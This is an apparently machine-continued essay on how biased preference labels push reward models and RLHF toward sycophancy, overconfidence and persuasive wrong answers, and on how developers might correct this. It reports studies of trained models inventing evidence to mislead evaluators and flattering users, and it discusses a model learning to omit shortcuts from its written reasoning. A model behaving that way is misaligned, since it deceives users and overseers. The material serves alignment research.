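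Suppose that before training, a model gives a worse answer with a persuasive rationale 20% of the time and a better, plain answer 80% of the time. The reward model has learned from biased labels to score the worse answer 0.5 higher. After training, the model gives the worse answer 29% of the time with β at 1, 65% with β at 4, and 97% with β at 10. If the reward model had measured quality correctly, training would have made the worse answer less common at all three values of β.

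For a feature g, which is 1 when an answer has it and 0 otherwise, Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes its frequency by:

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

The covariance in the numerator is positive if answers with the feature have larger values of e^(βr), on average, than answers without it. The covariance and the average in the denominator are both calculated over the original model's answers. Under light pressure, whether the feature becomes more or less common depends on which kind of answer scores higher on average. Under heavy pressure, a few extremely high-scoring answers can matter more than the average, so a feature may become more common even though it usually lowers the score.

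The change also depends on the original model. It is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of that model's answers that have the feature. If the model almost never gives the persuasive wrong answer, training has little to amplify. Biased labels should therefore do the most damage on questions where the model already gives a mix of right and persuasive wrong answers.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N sampling: they generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest. This has a similar effect. If 20% of answers include the rationale and the reward model scores all of those above the rest, the answer kept will include it 59% of the time when there are four to choose from and 97% of the time when there are 16.

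Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward models often scored agreement with a false belief above correction, and that this caused the trained model's behavior to drift in every configuration they tried. But the formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. It also takes the reward model's scores as given, so a developer can't use it to measure how biased the labels were.

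### Agreement with the user

Most attempts to measure such a bias in real labels concern agreement with the user rather than explanations or hedges. Agreement is still a useful cue to test, because an answer that agrees with someone can seem better reasoned than it is.

In the best-known early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or better at matching the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a formula much like the one above, with a separate weight for each feature and no term for overall quality. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out sample, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on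 the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won. Being authoritative, which the researchers defined as confident or forceful writing that may lack nuance, was sometimes a stronger predictor. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the other features were equal.

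A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a γ of about 0.24, a quarter of the value in the worked example. A cue that weak reverses the result only if the other answer would otherwise have won less than 56% of the time. Optimization could still enlarge the cue's effect considerably. With β at 10, a lead of 0.24 would raise a 20% share to 73%. The true effects may also be larger than the estimates, because GPT-4 will have mislabeled some features and the statistical method pulled every weight toward zero. But these are correlations in existing data, so an answer that matches the user's beliefs may be better in some way the other features don't cover.

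Sharma and colleagues then tested agreement against correction directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that eating carrots improves night vision, and imagined a user stating each one and asking for a comment. To make the answer that agreed with the user as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared it with two truthful answers, one that only corrected the user and another that also explained why the user was wrong.

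The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The explanation made a large difference, which may be reasonable, since a correction with reasons is more useful. But the agreeing answers were persuasive too, so the scores may have depended more on how well each answer argued its case than on whether it was true.

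Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pair of answers, one agreeing with the misconception and one giving the truth with an explanation. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Because they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, their mistakes more likely came from convincing arguments they couldn't check than from wanting to hear agreement. The experiment is therefore better evidence about persuasive reasoning than about flattery, though most raters will never see an answer selected from thousands for its persuasiveness.

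Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed results. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, while the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 made it more likely to do so. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers also started from a model instructed to be sycophantic and chose the best of 4,096 answers. About 75% of the answers chosen by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen by a perfect judge of truthfulness. So in about half of these cases, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer highest even though at least one truthful answer was available.

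### When agreement is correct

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the question at Meta with a grader that takes account of whether the user's claim is valid. The grader is a language model that scores how far each answer agrees with the user, and it matched human judgments of inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time. They applied it to the Anthropic data set and two others:

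| Data set | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless answers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters in all three data sets slightly favored agreement, and this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In the Anthropic data, it was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

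Chatbot Arena is the exception, with a gap of 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Community Alignment, which gathers judgments from people in five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly preferred answers that agreed *less* with such invalid claims. Arena voters choose between replies to their own messages, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. Voters may be more forgiving of an answer that takes their side in a quarrel. But the three data sets also differ in their models and topics, so it isn't certain that the voters' role explains the difference.

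Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even when labels reward only appropriate agreement, a model may learn to associate agreement in general with reward if most users in the data set are right. This is another form of the problem of separating q from c, and it arises without any mistake by the raters. Sycophancy also has sources other than labels. In a separate experiment with 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points without any further training.

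### Confidence and hedges in reward models

Hosking and colleagues found that raters overlook more errors in assertive text. Hedged answers also lose slightly more often in preference data. If reward models learn these patterns, they should give higher scores to confident wording whether or not the answer is right.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that express high confidence. They made two copies of the same answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently gave more reward to the copy with the higher confidence score. They did so for the better answer in each preference pair, where high confidence is appropriate, and also for the worse one.

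However, raters probably didn't teach the reward models this directly because, as the researchers point out, preference datasets generally don't contain numerical confidence scores. The reward models may have extended a preference for confident wording to this unfamiliar format, or they may have learned to associate confidence with quality during their initial training on ordinary text.

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. On a set of common-sense questions, the models gave a wide range of confidence scores before RLHF and mostly high ones afterward. This fits the idea that training exploits the reward model's bias, but RLHF didn't always make the scores less accurate. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For a version of Llama 3 that answered without writing out its reasoning,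 this error rose after RLHF on two sets of questions and fell on four. On those four, the model's accuracy had improved, which brought it closer to the model's high confidence.

More recent reward models have a similar bias against hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a standard ranking of reward models. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and were otherwise identical. A good reward model should score an unhedged right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer.

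All five reward models instead favored plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. They also picked the right answer over a wrong one less often when the right answer was hedged, which reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The opening words were sometimes enough to make a wrong answer beat a right one, which is more serious than a dislike of hedges between equally good answers. Training a language model against such a reward model could teach it to drop its hedges on the questions where users need them.

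Human labels are a plausible source of this bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces it to raters' dislike of expressed uncertainty and their failure to notice errors in assertive text. In some earlier results reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones such as "I'm certain" and gave hedged statements negative scores. The negative sign means little, because only differences between scores matter. The ranking fits well with human labels as the source, because they also favor plain text over both hedges and claims of certainty. A reward model that simply favored confidence would have scored the emphatic statements highest.

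This similarity doesn't establish that raters marked answers down because of the hedges, since hedged answers in the training data may have been wrong more often. Developers' other choices also affect what a reward model favors. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model preferred long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

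### Does training make errors harder to catch?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at misleading people, which none of the results above shows. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

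The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages and once with a reward model that had learned from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. Nobody had collected enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model for code, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They had noticed that evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

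The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both tasks, while the models became hardly any more accurate. Evaluators used the full three minutes for reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

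The trained model's arguments show how this happened. Before training, the model sometimes switched sides partway through an argument or gave evidence unrelated to its choice. Afterward, it argued consistently for one option and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of the "statement and statistics". The evaluator apparently took the figures as reasons for the answer, but training had only favored arguments that scored well.

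Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer of the wrong outputs than they did after ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Truncated stories and a missing passage

The reading results are much less general than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two serious problems, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts).

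During training, the code cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% of them didn't contain enough information to settle the question, so the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models couldn't have recognized the right answer either, because they saw only the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring, not the passage.

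In the formula's terms, this setup hid q and left only c, so training could improve only how convincing the argument sounded. When the critics repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, whatever they were about.

They then reran the version with general preferences, but used the newer Llama 3.1 model, had it reason before answering, and showed both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to the shortened passages and hid the story from the reward model again, accuracy barely rose above chance. But unlike in their repeat of the original setup, it didn't fall while the reward went up. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the change of model or prompt must also have affected the result.

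Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. They said real raters don't have time to check a long article against every argument, so hiding the passage from the reward model imitates realistic supervision. They also said that common training software shortens inputs and that many companies lack the computing power for long ones. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits, and that the human judges in the earlier work it drew on had other information for checking an argument.

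The reply is stronger for the reward model than for the model being trained. Raters who judge two long answers in a few minutes often can't check them against a source, so a reward model that scores only how an argument sounds exaggerates a real problem. But hiding the passage from the model being trained doesn't imitate any weakness in raters, and it prevents the model from earning a high score by being right, which a developer would normally want it to be able to do.

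The critics did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would find the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing than its earlier ones. Even if they did, they could still be misled less often overall. Suppose training raises accuracy from 49% to 72% but also raises the false positive rate from 47% to 70%, as in the original experiment. Out of 100 answers, evaluators would accept about 24 wrong ones before training and about 20 afterward.

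The critics also did not revisit the reading experiment behind the 24.1-point figure, though its reward model had the same blind spot. In the programming experiment, the code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The critics don't expect this to explain most of the effect, so the programming result is the more reliable of the two. But its reward came from automatic tests, not human labels. The result shows that training can exploit a shallow check that people also rely on, but it is not direct evidence about explanations or tone.

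### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model discloses about its own reasoning. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks and accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model can then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If it mentions fewer shortcuts after training, the developer can't tell from that alone which it has learned.

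The mechanism in this example is the same as with a cue, even though no biased rater is involved. The penalty depends partly on what the text mentions, and leaving something out may be easier than changing the behavior.

Preference labels could have a similar effect if raters saw reasoning traces and marked down any that included an admission of guessing or cutting corners. The traces would become more reassuring, and readers who took them as the model's reasons would be less likely to notice when they weren't.

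## Changing what raters see and in what order

A developer can try to keep a cue from influencing the labels by changing what raters see before they decide. Researchers have tested most ways of doing this on fact-checking or on questions with known answers. The only experiments covered here that collected preference labels tested rater training and the wording of the question, and their raters compared routes on a map rather than written answers.

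### Evidence without a verdict

A rater can use a source to check a claim without being told what to conclude. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether showing raters only a source works better than also showing them an AI's reasoning and verdict.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth. They built an AI assistant that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

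The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while ordinary raters working alone were right on 75.1%. But the raters did better on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 0.62 or lower, of which it got only 60.5% right. A developer would most want human judgment on these sentences, so the researchers used them to compare ways of helping raters.

They assigned about 72 people to each of ten groups. One group worked without help. Eight saw different selections from the assistant's output, and the last saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone could also search online. These are the most informative results:

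| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, but the split results fit 67.3%.)

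Search results with quotes were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy significantly (p = .023). They helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but raters who saw them did much worse than raters without help when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also did significant harm on sentences the assistant got wrong. The losses from a verdict alone, or from reasoning without a verdict, were not statistically significant.

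The assistant's reasoning and verdicts misled raters even though the interface displayed warnings in several places that its output could be misleading. In a further experiment, the researchers offered to double raters' pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right, but the reasoning and verdicts still misled them.

Quotes may work better because they are quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A rater can compare a quote with a claim in seconds, but checking a chain of reasoning can take as long as working out the answer.

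The experiment detected no harm, but it could have missed a small loss because the assistant was wrong on only about 110 of the sentences. The assistant was also separate from the chatbot that had written the sentences. To hide a chatbot's own reasoning from raters, a developer would have to cut the explanation out of the answer, which the experiment didn't test.

Every form of help also slowed raters down. Across the ten groups, raters averaged about 14 sentences an hour, or about four minutes each, and quotes took longer than most other forms of help. A preference label usually covers two whole answers, each with many sentences.

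### Practiced raters and other tasks

When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking, quotes no longer improved accuracy. Raters working without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences. Those who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, did significantly worse, at 70.0%, but the difference was no longer significant when the confidence scores were removed. Weaker raters may also have dropped out of the pool, so the rise in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that individual raters learned.

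Practice also complicates the paper's headline result. The researchers used people's majority verdict on the 280 difficult sentences and the assistant's verdict on the rest. Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 87.7% for the assistant alone, 89.3% when raters had no help and 91.3% when they saw quotes. But many of the raters who saw quotes had already taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without quotes and 90.5% with them, so practice may account for much of the earlier difference.

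*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied more varied tasks, using a collected set of 1,886 questions on subjects including science, long stories and deception. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

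Most of this gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the standard Jain and colleagues used, because people did no worse with the suggestions than they would have without help. Still, the suggestions did little to help people catch the model's errors. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right. None of the groups saw evidence alone, so the study doesn't test the benefit of quotes.

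Interviews suggest that one reason a confidence score can do harm is that people may take it as a sign that the system has checked its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked eight people what they thought a chatbot's stated confidence meant. One took high confidence to mean "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Others thought the score meant the share of the answer that was true, or how closely the answer followed its source.

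In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence and source indicators had small effects on how people perceived an answer. The effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Raters usually don't find out, so even a small effect would remain.

### Arguments for both sides

Quotes don't help much when the rater can't tell what follows from them. Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks one. It is meant to counter persuasive explanations for wrong answers, because the opponent has a reason to point out the flaws. Researchers usually compare debate with a single advocate arguing for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

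The strongest result comes from debates between people. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Debaters read a science fiction story and argued about a hard question on it. The judge hadn't read the story but could see short passages that the debaters revealed, highlighted to show they were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single advocate. Debates were also about a third shorter. But when GPT-4 argued in place of people, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

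Their analysis of the errors suggests that debate will compare better with hearing a single advocate as arguers become more skilled. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the mistakes after hearing a single advocate, the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled advocate would probably do more often.

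In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later found a clear advantage for debate when AI debaters argued about similar stories. Each debater generated several arguments and kept the most persuasive. People judged more accurately after a debate than after a single advocate, whether they read a finished transcript (p = .001) or questioned the debaters themselves (p = .048). Questioning the debaters made judges no more accurate than reading the transcript, so a developer could save raters' time by giving them the transcript.

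Debate has also helped people judge claims outside fiction. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from a single adviser.

A more recent experiment gives weaker support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates (p = .028) but changed little after a single advocate (51.3% before and 48.8% after). These percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people respectively, and with so few people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. A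 group that starts at 41% would also rise toward 50% if the debate only confused people into guessing. When several judges voted, accuracy rose more, from 43.1% to 62.5%, but having judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

These results may differ partly because the debaters had different types of evidence available. Khan and colleagues warn that their findings depend on verified quotes, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study had no story to quote from.

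All these comparisons are also somewhat unfair to the single adviser, which was wrong about half the time by design. Rahman and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate what a better adviser would achieve. People ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued against it. For an adviser that is right on a share *p* of the claims, people's expected accuracy is therefore:

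Accuracy = 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This reaches 70%, the figure for debate, when *p* is about 0.7. If people treat a better adviser the same way, someone who only wants right answers should prefer a single adviser that is right more than 70% of the time.

The 37% figure is the important one for catching a model's errors. Debate improves on it if people are right about 70% of the time whichever side the model would have taken alone. That assumption may be too optimistic, because a model that gets a question wrong may also argue badly for the right answer.

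Raters who see arguments for both sides may also ignore them. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw two opposing outputs judged 64.9% of the difficult sentences correctly, slightly less than raters without help. The outputs didn't help when the assistant was right or hurt when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues think raters may have skipped the outputs because they were twice as long as the next longest form of help. They also hadn't trained the assistant to argue for both verdicts. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations and the paired arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first study were more promising, but neither result was conclusive.

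Debate is also slow, and Rahman and colleagues' participants took about 11 minutes to judge a single claim. A faster option is to show the answer with one critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that this gave AI judges most of the benefit of a full debate on code and logic problems. The critique helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Human raters in a hurry might well also accept a critique without checking it.

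### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Automation bias begins when a rater sees the machine's answer, so a developer can ask the rater to answer first. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick reaction and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

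The best-known test of forcing functions with AI advice is a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The most effective forcing functions also tend to frustrate people, which is a problem for a developer whose raters do the same task all day.

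People who commit to an answer first can still be misled by a persuasive argument. Rahman and colleagues' participants all recorded a judgment before they heard from the adviser. In the 140 sessions where they were right at first and the adviser then argued for the wrong answer, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Jones and colleagues' students also answered first, and many still switched to the AI's wrong answer. Everyone in these experiments had to answer first, so the results don't show how many more people would have been misled otherwise.

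Rahman and colleagues' study shows little sign that giving a first answer makes raters stubborn. When participants began with a wrong judgment and the adviser argued for the right one, they changed their minds 75% of the time.

When raters write their own answer before reading two chatbot answers, the record of it may be more useful for preference labels than its effect on them. Suppose a rater writes that calling an ambulance in Japan is free, then prefers the chatbot answer that mentions a fee. The developer can see that something in the text changed the rater's mind and can send the item to someone with more time. If the rater had started with no idea, their own answer would be a guess and would add little. For the many prompts with no single right answer, raters could note what a good answer would need to include before they read either chatbot answer.

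### One claim at a time

Judging claims separately could weaken the halo effect and make a single false statement harder to miss.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into claims, matches each to evidence in scientific papers and marks those without support. Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited one draft by a language model with this interface and another with an ordinary interface that cited sources. They trusted the model less with the claim-by-claim display, rating their trust at 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22. But they changed the draft no more than with the ordinary interface, which they found easier to use.

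The measure of change counted edited words, so a small but important correction would barely have registered. Even so, the result is a warning for developers that a more skeptical rater may not act on that skepticism when checking takes effort.

A program that splits up answers can also miss claims, and nobody will check the ones it misses. In two tests on existing data sets, PaperTrail's program found 88% and 62% of the claims. Xu and colleagues found a more basic problem when they had GPT-5-mini divide questions into smaller tasks and sent the uncertain ones to people. This seemed to help with searching for facts and understanding long stories, but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced tasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

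Having raters judge every claim and then counting the errors they find may not identify the better answer. Suppose two answers make 11 claims each, with one false claim in the first and three in the second. A rater who catches 60% of false claims but also rejects 20% of true ones will reject an average of 2.6 claims in the first answer and 3.4 in the second. A gap of less than one claim will often disappear or reverse by chance. Counting also gives a wrong date in an aside the same weight as a wrong answer to the question. Having raters judge only the claims that the two answers disagree on and that matter to the person asking would reduce both problems and save time.

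### Finding errors before choosing a winner

Raters who judge claims separately must still turn those judgments into a preference. Coyne proposes collecting a separate label for each quality, which would let a developer decide how to combine the labels. For example, the developer could rule that an answer with a false main claim always loses, however clear or friendly it is.

But separating the two jobs won't make raters better at finding errors. Hosking and colleagues' error-checkers and Park and colleagues' participants missed many errors even though the researchers asked about errors directly. The error-checking stage therefore needs other help, such as quotes or neutral wording.

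It also makes sense to do this stage first, because a rater who has already chosen a favorite may look harder for mistakes in the other answer, much as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers seemed to look for support for what they already believed. This argument rests on related evidence and has not been tested.

### Training raters and rewording the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed how people give preference labels and then trained reward models on the resulting labels. Their raters compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

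A rater can sensibly compare such routes by the points each vehicle has earned so far, or by how far each vehicle's decisions have fallen short of the best possible ones. The two methods can favor different vehicles, since one that stops for coins may have more points while one that heads for the goal is making better decisions. A reward model that assumes raters use one method will misinterpret labels from people who use the other.

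The researchers trained ten people to use each method and compared them with ten untrained people. Both kinds of training brought people's labels significantly closer to the intended method (p < .01). When other people learned a method on one kind of map and then rated routes on another, training in adding up points still worked, but training in judging decisions had no significant effect. The people trained to judge decisions reported more trouble concentrating, so the task may have tired them. The untrained group also already tended to judge by decisions, which left less room for improvement.

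Rewording the question is much easier but had smaller effects. Nine people each answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes shifted the labels significantly. On a map with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one way of judging the paths significantly moved people toward a different one. Developers therefore need to test a new question before using it.

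After raters learned to add up points, their labels matched that method more closely, but reward models trained on those labels performed comparatively poorly. Labels from raters trained to judge decisions improved the reward model.

These results suggest, but don't show, that asking raters "Which answer is more likely to be true?" would produce different labels from asking "Which answer is better?" In the experiments, people learned to apply a rule to routes whose value they could calculate, but raters comparing chatbot answers would have to disregard a confident tone or an empty "because" without knowing which answer is right. Jain and colleagues tried something similar with warnings, which didn't stop raters from following wrong verdicts. Practice with feedback might work better, particularly if it included well-argued wrong answers, but none of these experiments tested that.

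### One comparison, step by step

A developer could combine several of these methods in one comparison. Suppose a user asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Answer A is "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it is free." Answer B is "There is normally a fee, because ambulances carry trained staff and expensive equipment."

1. The rater sees only the question and writes "Probably a fee", with a confidence of 60%. This takes less than a minute.

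2. The rater then sees the point on which the answers disagree, in neutral wording and random order: "The caller pays nothing" and "The caller normally pays a fee". The hedge, the word "I" and the explanation are all hidden. A button lets the rater report a missing claim, in case the program that prepared the claims left out something important.

3. Below the claims are search results and word-for-word quotes from a separate program, without its reasoning, verdict or confidence. The program searches for support for both claims. The rater marks each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to tell, and selects the passage that settles it. A page about ambulance fees in another country doesn't count, so the rater also has to confirm that the passage is about Japan.

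4. If the quotes don't settle the question, the rater reads one short argument for each claim, with links to its sources, and can change the marks. The developer keeps both versions. If the rater still can't tell, the item goes to a specialist instead of becoming a forced choice.

5. Once the marks are final, the rater sees both answers in full and says which is clearer and which has the better tone. The rater also says whether the explanation in B tells the user anything useful.

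The rater finds an official page confirming that the call is free and marks B's claim as contradicted. At the last step, the rater still finds B clearer. The developer records A as the winner on accuracy and B as the winner on clarity, and a rule fixed in advance makes A the overall winner. The hedge in A doesn't count against its accuracy. With enough of these records, the developer can also check whether the model hedges more often when it is wrong, which would make its hedges worth keeping.

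A rater working at the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters would spend four minutes or more on the disputed claim and perhaps six or seven on the whole comparison. Some raters already take about that long on long answers, but each further disputed claim would add about four minutes. The developer could reserve the procedure for pairs of answers that conflict on something important and use an ordinary comparison for the rest.

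Nobody appears to have tested this combination on preference labels. A developer could test it by planting errors in some answers, as Findeis and colleagues did, and adding a persuasive explanation to half of those answers. The developer would randomly assign raters to this procedure or to an ordinary comparison, giving both groups the same total paid time. The developer would then count how often the answers with errors won, with and without the explanation, and how many usable labels each group produced.

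## Correcting labels afterwards and using AI raters

A developer who already has a large set of preference labels can no longer hide the cues from the raters, but can estimate how much a cue influenced the choices and correct for it, either in the scores or in the reward model. The developer could also replace the raters with AI judges, though this helps only if the cues affect AI judges less than people, or in different ways.

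### Subtracting the effect of style

Chatbot Arena turns users' choices between pairs of answers into a ranking of language models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a second ranking that corrects for length and formatting. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the method adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula, much like the cue term in the earlier examples:

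P(A's answer wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γz)

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of two language models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is how strongly that difference influences users. For length, z is the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a larger z when the answers are short (0.33 for 40 and 20 tokens) than when they are long (0.02 for 520 and 500 tokens).

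Suppose model A beats model B 50% of the time when their answers are equally long, and 62% of the time when A's answer is three times as long (z = 0.5). The formula fits these results if the models are equally strong and γ is about 1. If A usually writes the longer answer, it is ahead of B in the ordinary ranking but level with B in the corrected one.

In the real ranking, the correction moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than headings, bold text or lists. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone to the correction in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A developer could add the number of hedges or explanations in the same way.

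The regression can separate quality from style because it gives each model one strength for all its answers, then compares that model's long answers with its short ones. This assumes that the long answers are no better than the short ones. Li and colleagues point out that this is probably false for reasoning problems, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute some of the improvement to length and subtract it.

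### Changing only the cue

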